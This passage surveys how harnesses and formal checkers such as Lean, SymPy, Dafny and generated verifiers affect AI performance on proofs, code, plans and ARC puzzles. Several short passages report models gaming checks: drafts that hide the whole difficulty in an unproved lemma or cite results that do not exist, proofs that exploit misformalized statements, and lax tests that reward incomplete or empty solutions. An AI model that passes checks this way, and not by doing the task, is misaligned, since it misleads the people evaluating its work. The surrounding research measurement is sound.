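- The second agent adds AlphaProof, an earlier DeepMind system that searches for Lean proofs step by step. A prover can send it any gap in a draft, and AlphaProof returns a proof, a disproof or a failure.
- The evolutionary agent has no AlphaProof, but its provers share a database of unfinished proofs. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, ranks these drafts seven at a time for plausibility, clarity and novelty. The harness turns the rankings into ratings like those of chess players. Provers usually start from a highly rated draft, with a bonus for drafts that few of them have tried.
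- The full agent has both the database and AlphaProof.

A run on Erdős problem 125 shows how a prover uses AlphaProof. The problem concerns all sums of two numbers, one whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and so on) and one whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16 and so on). The question is whether these sums make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to any limit, however large. The prover guessed that they do not, wrote a draft with several lemmas, and sent the gaps to AlphaProof, which closed all but one in ten minutes. The remaining lemma contained nearly the whole problem. The prover split it into smaller claims, one about powers of 3 and 4 that lie close together and another about gaps in the sums near those powers. AlphaProof then proved everything that was left.

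Tsoukalas and colleagues ran all four agents on the 9 of 353 Erdős problems that the full agent had already solved. The table gives the share of ten runs that found a proof, with ten provers in each run.

| Erdős problem | Basic | With AlphaProof | With evolution | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12(i) | 100% | 100% | 70% | 80% |
| 12(ii) | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 125 | 10% | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| 138 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
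| 152 | 80% | 80% | 30% | 10% |
| 741(i) | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 846 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 26 and 741(ii) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The basic agent solved all nine problems at least once. At these success rates, one run per problem would solve an average of 7.9 problems with the basic agent and 7.2 with the full one. The full agent did better only on problem 125, where it succeeded five times and the basic agent once. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven, but would be much less likely to produce the basic agent's lead of eight successes to one on problem 152.

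The full agent compares better on cost. A proof typically cost a few hundred dollars. On problems 125 and 138, the full agent was two to five times cheaper than the basic agent, with or without AlphaProof, but on the others it cost about twice as much. These figures leave out AlphaProof's running cost of about $60 per problem, which Tsoukalas and colleagues say would not change the ranking beyond the margin of error. They also cover only successful runs. On problem 125, nine in ten of the basic agent's runs failed, so its true cost per proof was far higher than reported.

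Evolution without AlphaProof never beat the basic agent on any of the nine problems. A likely reason is that the ratings come from a model judge and not from Lean, which can only check whether a draft compiles and which gaps remain. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the top-rated drafts from problems that the full agent failed to solve. Many left the whole difficulty in one unproved lemma that restated the theorem, and telling the model not to do this did not stop it. Other drafts relied on "known results" that do not exist. A shared database can spread such drafts among provers that would otherwise make their mistakes independently.

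### The nine problems favour the full agent

The comparison included only problems that the full agent had already solved. It therefore left out any that only the basic agent could solve, so the basic agent could at best match the full agent.

Problem 152 suggests that the basic agent may be able to solve some problems the full agent missed. The full agent solved it in only one of ten reruns. If its chances were similar in the original search, it had a 90% chance of missing the problem, and nobody would then have learned that the basic agent can usually solve it. The other 344 problems could include more like this one, as well as some like problem 125, where the full agent has the better odds but was unlucky. To learn which harness finds more proofs for the same money, researchers would have to run the basic agent on all 353 problems, and the original search was too expensive to repeat without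 good reason.

The choice of model mattered more than any of these differences. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the basic agent with two smaller models, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, giving each 100 attempts and 24 hours per problem. Neither solved any of the nine problems, despite receiving Lean's verdicts. Gemini 3.0 Flash also solved none when it could call AlphaProof, and AlphaProof solved none on its own.

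### A minimal loop on 492 conjectures

AlphaProof Nexus also attempted 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), where contributors record sequences and their unproved observations about them. The full agent proved 44. In August 2026, Adamczewski of Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, gave the same formal statements to newer models in a much simpler harness (*OEIS Open*, 2026).

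The harness is a single loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It gives the model a command line, a text editor, and a meter that shows the remaining time and budget. A model resolves a conjecture by proving it or its negation in Lean.

| System | Resolved, of 492 | Average cost of a resolved conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, minimal loop | 147 (30%) | $10 |
| GPT-5.5, minimal loop | 26% | $6 |
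| Gemini 3.5 Flash, minimal loop | 22% | $9 |
| AlphaProof Nexus, full agent | 44 (9%) | roughly $10 |

The minimal loop ran once per conjecture, with a limit of $50. With 492 conjectures, the standard error on a score of 30% is about two percentage points, so chance cannot explain the gap. A laxer checker cannot explain it either, because both teams checked proofs with the same program, SafeVerify. When Adamczewski rechecked Opus 4.8's proofs with a second program, the total fell only from 147 to 144.

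Adamczewski concludes that giving a model simple tools and letting it decide how to use them may be better, but the comparison changed several things at once.

The models are the most obvious difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February 2026, GPT-5.5 about two months later and Opus 4.8 about three. Running Gemini 3.1 Pro in the minimal loop would have separated the effect of the harness from that of the model, but Adamczewski did not do this.

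OEIS Open's minimal harness also had tools that AlphaProof Nexus's elaborate one lacked. The provers in AlphaProof Nexus could edit a Lean file and call AlphaProof. The models in OEIS Open could also write and run Python programs and use SageMath, a computer algebra system. These tools help with integer sequences because a program can search for counterexamples. One accepted disproof refutes a 2013 conjecture by the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun with the number 550,172, which would be very hard to find by hand.

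The two teams counted solutions differently, too. DeepMind counted only the 44 conjectures left after people confirmed that the formal statement was right and the result was new. Its agent also had to prove that each formal definition gave the sequence's first few terms correctly. Adamczewski took the statements as they were and reviewed none of the 147. Some are certainly faulty. In one, "every positive integer" had become "every natural number", and a model refuted the conjecture by using zero as a counterexample.

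In *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, posted to a mailing list for OEIS contributors, Adamczewski (2026) recommended scepticism about any conjecture that a model settled for under $5. According to the costs published with the benchmark, about 80 of Opus 4.8's 147 solutions cost $5 or more. As a rough correction, discarding all the cheaper ones, many of which are probably fine, would still leave nearly twice as many as AlphaProof Nexus found. At least one of the more expensive solutions also rests on a faulty statement, but misformalization alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

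A newer model in a plain loop beat an older model in an elaborate harness, at a similar cost per solution. This does not show that Gemini 3.1 Pro would have done better in the plain loop.

### Adding structure to the same model

OEIS Open includes a second experiment that does keep the model fixed. On 100 randomly chosen conjectures, with a limit of $200 each, Adamczewski compared the minimal loop with two richer versions. One let the model delegate work to subagents, keep a memory and maintain a to-do list, and gave it longer instructions. The other added an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers.

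Neither version measurably changed the scores of Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash. No model's scores varied by more than about five points across the three set-ups. This is a fairer test of structure than most because the spending limit was the same throughout.

This test is not very sensitive. With 100 conjectures and a score near 40%, the standard error is about five points. Comparing set-ups on the same conjectures is more precise, but it could still miss a gain of three or four points. The library may also have contained little that was useful for these problems. For 47% of the conjectures, the OEIS entry for the sequence lists no links or references, so there may have been no relevant literature to find.

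The spending curves give a sense of how much extra budget would produce a possible gain of that size. Adamczewski recorded how much each run had spent when it resolved a conjecture, and plotted the share resolved by each level of spending. The share rose by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending. At that rate, doubling the budget adds about three points and tripling it adds about five. The experiment could therefore have missed a benefit as large as that from doubling the budget, but probably not one as large as that from a tenfold increase.

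The curves were still rising at $200, where the best model, Claude Fable 5, resolved 44% of the subset. Extrapolating the line gives about 54% at a limit of $2,000 per conjecture. Even the measured curves are approximate, because the models were told their budgets and may have paced their work to fit.

### AIProver: an add-on that nearly doubled the score

Results on a different task point the other way. *AIProver* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on research-level formalization. Each system is given a theorem and its proof in ordinary mathematical language and has to write the definitions, theorem and proof in Lean. Of the 771 problems, 700 come from the library of Mizar, an older proof assistant, and 71 from a textbook on logic and complexity. A problem counts as solved if at least one of four attempts compiles, has no gaps and states the right theorem.

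AIProver is a specialist for this task. It combines an open model, Leanstral-1.5, with a harness that an automatic search designed. It can work alone or as an add-on to a general coding agent. As an add-on, it works as follows:

1. The coding agent lists the definitions, the parts of the theorem and the main lemmas.
2. It sends the whole problem to four parallel sessions of AIProver, each of which can take up to 200 turns with Lean.
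3. It reads the files that compile and checks whether they say the same thing as the original text.
4. If none does, it corrects the formal statement, splits the proof into separate lemmas and sends each one back to AIProver.
5. It assembles the pieces and checks the final file again.

Jana and colleagues compared this with two other Lean add-ons, Numina-Lean-Agent and Math Inc.'s open-source harness OpenGauss. The Claude models ran in Claude Code and the GPT models in OpenAI's equivalent, Codex.

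| Model | One call | Plain coding agent | With OpenGauss | With Numina-Lean-Agent | With AIProver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11.3% | 14.8% | 27.4% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.0% | 41.9% | 54.3% | 72.5% | 79.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 22.8% | 20.4% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25.2% | 34.1% | 41.9% | 44.5% | 62.4% |

These are very large gains for recent frontier models, but the plain coding agents were a weak baseline. They got no feedback from Lean while working and had no copy of Mathlib to search. Claude Code averaged fewer than two turns per attempt, compared with 15 when it ran with Numina-Lean-Agent. The increase from 41.9% to 79.8% therefore includes the benefit of Lean feedback, which even the simplest harness in OEIS Open had. It also reflects extra computing, since an attempt cost about $0.81 with Claude Code alone and $1.55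 with AIProver.

The comparison among the three add-ons is more informative because all of them use Lean. With Opus 5, their scores ranged from 54.3% to 79.8%, with AIProver the highest. AIProver also cost less per attempt than Numina-Lean-Agent ($2.03) and OpenGauss ($1.80), so higher spending does not explain its lead. But it had the advantage of a second model trained for the task, partly on other material from the Mizar library. Its lead over Numina-Lean-Agent came from algebra and number theory. On the 471 problems in logic, set theory and related fields, the two scored nearly the same with Opus 5, at 70.7% and 70.1%.

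Scoring is another weakness, because Lean cannot check whether the formal theorem matches the original text. Two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, judged this instead. For the Mizar problems, each compared the theorem with both the English text and the Mizar original. A solution had to pass every comparison, which should limit false acceptances. However, AIProver's add-on has the coding agent run a similar check before submitting, so some of its advantage could come from passing checks by judges that resemble the coding agent.

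### How much of the gain comes from the harness?

Jana and colleagues also built up their system one part at a time with Leanstral-1.5, which separates the contributions more clearly.

| Leanstral-1.5 set-up | Compiles | Complete, with the right theorem |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 18.4% | 3.0% |
| Lean tools | 27.4% | 12.6% |
| Hand-built harness | 57.6% | 15.7% |
| Harness after automatic search | 84.4% | 22.6% |
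| The same approach with further training of the model | 94.8% | 36.7% |

The automatic search starts from the hand-built harness. A coding agent reads reports of its failures and rewrites the harness program. The search accepts the new version if its average score on 300 training problems is higher than that of every earlier version. It keeps the rejected versions so that the coding agent can see which changes did not work.

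For this model, access to Lean tools added 9.6 percentage points to the final score, and the two harness steps together added another 10. But the better harness mostly helped files compile. The automatic search raised the share of files that compiled by 27 points, but raised the share that were also complete and correct by only 7. Further training raised the complete and correct share by 14 points, more than either harness step did.

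Even the automatic search did not clearly beat human design. OpenGauss, running the untrained Leanstral-1.5, scored 21.5%, about the same as the harness the search produced.

### Do newer models make harnesses unnecessary?

Simple loops may succeed because newer models plan, split problems and track their own progress, which harnesses once had to make them do. Tsoukalas and colleagues lean towards this view. They chose the full agent because simple loops were doing poorly on competition problems when they planned their search. By the time they tested the basic agent on the Erdős problems, it was nearly as good as the full agent. Smaller models failed in the same loop, which also fits this explanation.

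Evidence from outside mathematics is similar. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those two products with the evaluation group's own simpler harnesses by the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Neither product did better than METR's harnesses with Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding harnesses, notes that a deliberately minimal one reportedly fixed about 74% of the software bugs in a well-known benchmark. It proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that success rises with harness complexity at first and then flattens.

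In the AIProver results, the gain from a given harness did not shrink from one model generation to the next, as it should have if newer models made harnesses unnecessary. OpenGauss added 12.6 points to Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and 12.4 points with the newer Opus 5. With Codex, it lowered GPT-5.5's score by 2.4 points but raised GPT-5.6 Sol's by 7.8. Plain coding agents added little or nothing to a single call with the older models but 9 to 19 points with the newer ones. The newer models were better at using a harness, at least on this task. This is only a rough check because OpenGauss provides both Lean feedback and structure, and the gain from one could have grown while the gain from the other shrank.

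Other sources disagree about which models benefit most. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* found that the more powerful models improved most. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models designed harnesses for weaker ones on tasks outside mathematics, and the gains shrank as the model using the harness got stronger. The paper also warns that a harness can disturb answers that a strong model already gets right.

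Both findings can hold if the gain depends on how hard the task is for the model. A model that is too weak cannot use the feedback or carry out the plan. With gpt-oss-120b as planner, for example, Hilbert did no better than its prover alone. A model that already solves nearly everything has little left to gain. The benefit would then be largest between these extremes, and a stronger model would shift that range to harder tasks, not eliminate it. This is a plausible reading of scattered results, but no single experiment has measured the gain across the full range of difficulty.

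*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) found that specialised agents outperformed general ones on interactive puzzles and other computer tasks. The general agents used the same model, had access to the same task information and had general-purpose tools. The paper was testing the idea that a capable enough model might build useful procedures for itself, leaving little advantage to a harness designed for one task.

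### Does the verifier matter more than the structure?

A second explanation is that most of the improvement comes from Lean, so any harness that passes Lean's errors back to a strong model is good enough. If so, adding Lean should help a great deal, and rearranging the rest of the harness should help little.

When the formal statement is given, most of the evidence suggests that simple harnesses do about as well as elaborate ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved no Putnam problems in one-shot attempts but all 12 in h1's plain loop. The basic and full versions of AlphaProof Nexus had similar success rates overall, and subagents and memory made no measurable difference in OEIS Open. The main exception is LEAP, which gained from sharing lemmas between branches.

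The prediction fails on formalization, where three add-ons with the same model and proof assistant differed by as much as 25 points, probably because Lean can check only part of that task. Plain Claude Code with Opus 5 produced at least one file that compiled for 92.2% of the problems, but a complete proof of the right theorem for only 41.9%. For about half the problems, then, it produced something that Lean would accept but the judges would not. More Lean feedback alone would not reveal that kind of mistake. AIProver's harness instructs the coding agent to look for it by comparing the formal statement with the original and repairing it where they differ.

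Extra structure therefore seems most useful where the formal checker leaves something important unchecked. A strong model can keep trying with little guidance when passing Lean's check is enough, but otherwise the harness has to supply the missing check. This is only the best available interpretation, because the two groups of studies differ in many other ways. One result also fits it poorly. According to Jana and colleagues, existing Lean harnesses like Numina-Lean-Agent aim only for code that compiles, yet Numina-Lean-Agent with Opus 5 came within about seven points of AIProver. Spending 15 turns on a problem instead of two may by itself lead a model to write more faithful definitions, perhaps because it no longer has to simplify them to make sure they compile.

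The kind of structure also matters. *Harness Engineering* cites an experiment on an automatically improved coding harness in which new tools added 3.3 points, long-term memory added 5.6, and changes to the code between the model and its tools added 2.2. Rewriting the instructions alone lowered the score by 2.3 points. The command line in OEIS Open may be another case where a tool matters more than an elaborate workflow.

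### Does structure pay only on long tasks?

The remaining explanation is that a plain loop is enough for most problems, but a long search needs a way to store partial results and coordinate several workers. DeepMind's cost figures suggest this, because the full agent was cheaper on problem 125, by far the hardest of the nine for the basic agent.

The other problems do not follow the pattern. Problem 152 was the second hardest for the basic agent, and the full agent did much worse on it. Both agents solved problem 138 every time, yet the full agent was cheaper. A variant of the full agent with one prover that drew its starting points from the database also did worse than the basic agent. The database apparently helps only when several provers work in parallel and can share progress, and even then only on some problems.

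An elaborate harness can help on short runs, and it doesn't always help when long runs are allowed. In OEIS Open, the richer harness made no measurable difference, even with up to $200 and 72 hours per conjecture. In formalization, using Numina-Lean-Agent with Claude Code raised the score by 30 points over Claude Code alone, although the average attempt took only about seven minutes, compared with five for Claude Code alone.

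These experiments may not have included proofs long enough to make coordination essential. Memory and shared lemmas should matter more once a proof no longer fits in one model's working context, but most of the OEIS conjectures that models resolved cost only a few dollars each. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* has harder problems. It contains 68 open problems selected for their interest and difficulty, and the best model resolved 3% of them at $300 each. Comparing a plain and an elaborate harness on these problems, with the same model, checker and budget, would be more informative than another comparison on problems that a plain loop can already solve. However, with so few successes, the test would need a much larger budget to tell the two harnesses apart.

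## Does checking help as much with calculations, code, plans and puzzles?

Many tasks besides mathematical proof have formal checkers, but most check less of the answer than Lean does. Adding a checker usually raises scores on these tasks too, but rarely as much as Lean did on the Putnam problems, and several of the largest gains needed a much larger budget.

### Checking equations while the model writes

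Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, tested a harness that looks for errors while the model is still writing its answer. Ordinary software picks out each completed equation and passes it to SymPy, a computer algebra program, which substitutes numbers for the variables and compares the two sides. If the values differ, the harness deletes everything after the faulty step and adds a short remark that gives both values and suggests redoing the step. The remark gives no hint about the correct derivation, and the harness intervenes at most three times per question.

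A pass means only that the two sides of an equation agreed at the sampled numbers. The harness checks each equation in isolation, so a correct calculation based on a misread question passes. The harness can also reject a correct equation. In a problem where x is positive, √(x²) = x is true, but it would fail if SymPy tested x = −2.

The test used 2,700 problems from ASyMOB, a benchmark of symbolic mathematics, and ran each problem five times with and without the checks.

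| Model | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, checked | Right all five times, plain | Right all five times, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 796 problems | 958 problems |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 428 | 451 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 254 | 255 |

These gains are modest but take very little extra computation. The models wrote only 6–7% more text, which would be enough for hardly any extra attempts, and each check took about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. The number of problems Qwen3-30B solved on every attempt rose by a fifth.

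The benefit of checking depends on whether the checker finds an error and whether the model can then recover. Depending on the model, 22–72% of the wrong answers contained an equation that the checker could identify as wrong. With the checks on, the models reached the right answer in 21–51% of those cases. About 82% of Qwen3-30B's improvement came from problems it already solved some of the time. The checks helped little on problems it always failed.

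Elimelech and colleagues compared only plain and checked answers, so their results don't separate the effect of locating the error from the effect of a prompt to think again. The location probably matters more, because the early self-correction experiments found that simply asking a model to reconsider usually lowered accuracy. All three models they tested are small and open, and a frontier model may make fewer errors of this kind.

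### Using algebra to choose among answers

A harness can also use SymPy after the model has finished, to choose among several solutions. *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tried this on TPBench, a set of physics problems from undergraduate to research level. A model wrote 50 solutions to each problem, and the harness kept only one of any that gave the same numerical results. A model judge then went through each remaining solution step by step, writing and running a SymPy script for every calculation it could. The harness repeated the judging ten times and returned the solution with the best average verdict.

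The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on the 11 hardest problems. The last column pools the published results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o4-mini-high, 86 model-problem pairs in total.

| Method | Gemini 2.5 Pro, hardest level | All 86 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, on average | 29.3% | 34% |
| Model judge without SymPy | 27.3% | 31% |
| Majority vote | 36.4% | 49% |
| Model judge with SymPy | 54.5% | 56% |
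| Any of the 50 solutions correct | 63.6% | 70% |

Only part of the rise from 29.3% to 54.5% can be credited to the algebra, because majority voting over the same 50 solutions reached 36.4%. The remaining gap is two problems out of 11. Over all 86 pairs, the judge with SymPy solved 48 and voting solved 42. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, voting was slightly ahead on the next level down, and the two methods tied on 20 AIME problems.

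The contrast between the two judges is much larger. Without SymPy, the judge chose solutions no better than the average single attempt. Some of the difference may come from the step-by-step instructions rather than the algebra, since the simpler judge gave only an overall verdict. Even with SymPy, the judge's verdicts are not guaranteed to be correct, because the judge decides which steps to test and how to write the scripts, and SymPy cannot handle some of the mathematics that physicists use, such as general tensor calculus and path integrals.

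### Tests and specifications for programs

Unit tests are the usual verifier for code, but a wrong program can pass them, as the HumanEval results showed. Tests for larger software projects have the same weakness. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) examined DeepSWE, a benchmark with checks written by hand to accept any valid implementation. They removed one block of changes at a time from each reference solution, so every resulting version was incomplete. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one incomplete version still received full marks.

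Tests can also be too strict. Zhang and colleagues cite a review in which 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, and flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the tasks that passed the review. A year later, researchers found that 26 of the 500 still had tests that accepted wrong repairs.

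A specification avoids the problem of choosing inputs, because it states what the program must do for all of them. For a sorting program, it might require the output to be in order and contain exactly the same items as the input. Without the second condition, a program could pass by always returning an empty list. The model has to write the program and a proof that it meets the specification.

Three languages are common for this work: Dafny, Verus (for Rust programs) and Lean. In Dafny and Verus, an automatic solver does most of the proof, and the programmer supplies hints, such as a fact that stays true each time a loop repeats. Lean needs a more explicit proof, but its verdict depends on a small kernel, while Dafny's depends on a very large solver in which researchers have found bugs.

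*AlgoVeri* compares the languages directly by giving models the same 77 textbook algorithms with matching specifications in each. In the table, the first figure is the share of programs the formal verifier accepted. The second is the share that a model judge also found to use the requested algorithm.

| Model and budget | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 8 rounds of repair | 49% / 43% | 14% / 12% | 23% / 12% |
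| Gemini 3 Flash, 15 rounds | 56% / 40% | 26% / 25% | 9% / 8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, 15 rounds | 21% / 14% | 8% / 7% | 13% / 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, ten runs of 15 rounds | 44% / 29% | 13% / 10% | 26% / 14% |

The gap between the two figures reflects what the specification leaves out. A model asked for Union-Find, a method for tracking which items belong to the same group, sometimes skipped the step that makes it fast. The simpler version gives the same results, so it met the specification.

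Feedback helped most in Dafny, where Gemini 3 Flash nearly tripled its success rate over 15 rounds. It corrected its syntax within a few rounds and spent the remaining rounds on the logic. In Verus, it kept making syntax errors, and in Lean, it kept citing theorems that do not exist. Lean also looks somewhat worse because the specifications were matched across languages and do not follow the style that suits Lean best.

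Scores depend heavily on the difficulty of the programs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) gives results from the larger Vericoding Benchmark of 2025, which has many simple tasks. The best single model solved 67.5% in Dafny, 30.9% in Verus and 17.9% in Lean. On DafnyBench, where the program already exists and the model only has to restore missing hints, the best score rose from about 68% in the original study to 89% in the 2025 study. These models are now well behind the frontier, so current scores are probably higher.

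### Does a search guided by the verifier write better proofs?

Tan's thesis, completed at MIT in May 2026, also tests whether a more elaborate harness helps with verified programs. Tan gave 26 programming tasks in Lean to GPT-5.3 Codex. Even the simplest harness let the model use Lean's error messages to make up to five repairs. The more elaborate ones split a proof into smaller goals, as Hilbert does for mathematics, and the last of them also had a "proof reviser" that checked whether the search was making progress.

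| Set-up | Solved, of 26 | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attempt with five repairs | 12 | $19 |
| The same, with extra Lean tools | 6 | not recorded |
| One level of splitting, little repair | 7 | $58 |
| One level of splitting, with repair | 14 | $98 |
| Repeated splitting | 11 | $102 |
| Repeated splitting, larger budget | 15 | $154 |
| Repeated splitting, with repair and tools for each goal | 17 | $44 |
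| Full harness with proof reviser | 18 | $133 |

With one level of splitting, repair doubled the number of tasks solved from 7 to 14. Splitting the proof further did not help until the harness also handled repairs well. The best harness solved six more tasks than the direct loop but cost seven times as much, and the table has no result for the direct loop with the same $133 to spend on fresh attempts. The costs are approximate because the logs missed some spending. Each set-up was run only once, so chance could also explain part of the lead.

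On a larger Lean benchmark, VERINA, the full harness solved 7 of 42 tasks that simpler methods had failed, at a cost of $299. Another run of the simpler methods might have solved some of those seven.

The recursive harness did worst on the most realistic test. Tan built Dalek-Bench from a project to verify a cryptography library that the messaging app Signal uses. Of 30 Dalek-Bench tasks, GPT-5.3 Codex solved three with direct repair and five when it also had Lean tools. The recursive harness solved two, although that run was incomplete. The harness often spent its budget on smaller goals that did not lead to a proof.

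### Plans: a model proposes and a validator criticises

Kambhampati and colleagues, who doubted that language models could plan reliably, set out a design called LLM-Modulo in 2024. As *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) describes it, the model suggests a plan, and outside critics each check one aspect of it. The harness returns their objections to the model, which proposes another plan.

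The main critic can be a plan validator such as VAL. It checks the plan against a description of the task, written in the standard planning language PDDL, that lists what must be true before each action and what the action changes. Suppose a robot has to stack block A on block B, but block C is sitting on A. The validator rejects a plan that starts by picking up A, because a block must have nothing on it before the robot can pick it up. If every action is possible and the goal holds at the end, the plan is correct for the task as described, but it can still fail in the real world if the description is wrong.

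Early tests, including those by Stechly and colleagues with GPT-4, supported the design. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025) instead used VAL during training to check each step of a model's planning. A model trained this way might need fewer rounds with a validator afterwards.

Reasoning models score higher without a checker, which leaves less for a checker to add. *MathConstruct* (2025) shows this on problems that ask for a mathematical object with certain properties, which a program can test directly. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 60.5% when the harness only reported answers that could not be parsed, and 66.9% when the harness also ran the correct checker and described each mistake in detail. Some of that gain probably comes from the extra attempts. About a third of the problems remained unsolved even with a perfect checker, because the model still had to find the object.

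In some recent systems that carry the LLM-Modulo name, the model no longer plans. *SokoBench* (2026) tests reasoning models on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. In one set-up, people had already written the rules in PDDL, and the model only described the particular puzzle. A parser checked that the description was well formed, and a conventional planning program then found the shortest solution. The harness stopped after three failures.

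Because another program does the planning in this set-up, a success is little evidence of how much feedback improves a model's planning. The set-up may still be the better engineering choice where a good planner exists. Its weak point is the translation, because a description with one box in the wrong place can be well formed and lead to a correct solution of the wrong puzzle.

### The ARC puzzles

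Each puzzle in the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A harness can use the example pairs as a test by asking a model to write the rule as a program, running the program on the examples, and returning any mismatch. Like a unit test, this check is incomplete, since a program can reproduce all the examples and still have the wrong rule.

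The company Poetiq built such a harness. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, the harness runs and corrects the model's code and combines several independent runs. ARC Prize (2025), the non-profit organisation behind the benchmark, verified that it raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%. The cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to about $31.

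TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's own system for longer reasoning, scored 45% at $77.16 per puzzle. Poetiq's harness therefore used its budget better. However, the harness cost 38 times as much as Gemini 3 Pro alone, and the comparison did not include a majority vote over $31 worth of plain attempts, so it is unclear how much of the 23-point gain came from running the code.

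ARC Prize responded by creating a separate leaderboard category, "Model Refinements", so that readers would not attribute the score to the model alone. Under its current testing policy, official tests of models on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 use no harness or tools. The model receives the puzzle and returns a grid. Developers can submit harnesses to a community leaderboard. ARC Prize does not verify these entries by default, but it may verify exceptional open-source ones.

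ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games whose rules the player has to discover. The official tests use two harnesses. The standard one lets the model carry forward notes of its choice. The second preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that switching from the standard harness to the second reduced the cost and raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 98.6% at maximum reasoning effort, and from 17.5% to 98.0% at low effort.

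OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Neither change added a verifier. The games responded to each move in the same way under both harnesses, but the changes let the model remember what it had concluded from the responses, so such gains are evidence for the benefit of better memory rather than better checking.

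Astra also played in a third harness that let it run its own code. In a maze game with moving guards, it wrote one program to predict the patrols and another to compare its predictions with what happened, in effect building a checker that the task did not provide.

### Can a harness write the missing verifier?

Most everyday tasks have no test suite or validator, and writing one by hand takes a lot of work. In early 2025, *MathConstruct* reported that models had failed to write correct verifiers in initial experiments. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance presented Veritas, a harness that writes a verifier from the task and its starting files, without access to a reference solution or any attempt at the task.

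Veritas adds three things to a general coding agent:

- A list of the evidence that the verifier will have. If an agent writes that it has cancelled a booking, for example, the verifier should look in the database and not trust the message.
- A library of 19,603 rules from fields such as finance, law and airline service, for requirements that the task does not spell out. The agent looks up only those that apply.
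- Nine principles for writing the checks, such as accepting a correct result in an unexpected form.

The harness then tries out the new verifier and allows one repair if it crashes or accepts something known to be wrong.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often the generated verifiers agreed with the official ones. Raw agreement can mislead, because two verifiers that each pass half the answers at random will agree half the time. They therefore used Cohen's kappa, which is

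κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If chance agreement is 50% and the verifiers agree on 90% of answers, κ is 0.8. Zhang and colleagues counted a missing verdict as wrong. The table compares Veritas with seven ordinary agent harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, all running the model GLM-5.2.

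| Benchmark | Veritas | Best ordinary harness | Worst ordinary harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, customer service (58 tasks) | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs (138) | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Terminal-Bench, command-line work (33) | 0.47 | 0.39 | −0.04 |
| TB-Science, scientific computing (39) | 0.55 | 0.47 | −0.20 |

The model was the same throughout, so the choice of harness clearly matters. But Veritas's lead over the best ordinary harness is small and may not hold for every model. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex produced better verifiers than Veritas on all three of these benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues could compare. Agreement was also lower on the last two benchmarks in the table, which are a better guide to new tasks because they were not used to design Veritas.

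The generated verifiers were mainly too strict. On Terminal-Bench, those from Veritas accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Official verifiers were more often too lenient. Of 146 official τ²-bench checks, 23 gave full marks to an agent that did nothing. Another 33 rejected that agent but accepted at least one attempt that narrowly failed, such as a run missing one required step.

The likely reason is that people who write official verifiers usually have a correct solution to test against, so they notice if their check rejects it. They are less likely to try many solutions that are almost right. A model that writes a verifier in advance has no correct solution to test against, and it may guess details that the task leaves open. In one Terminal-Bench task, verifiers from two ordinary harnesses checked for a guessed exact answer and rejected the reference solution. Giving the model more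 information can make this worse. When Zhang and colleagues removed the nine principles but kept the evidence list and the rules, the agent added more checks, and κ on τ²-bench fell from 0.79 to 0.25.

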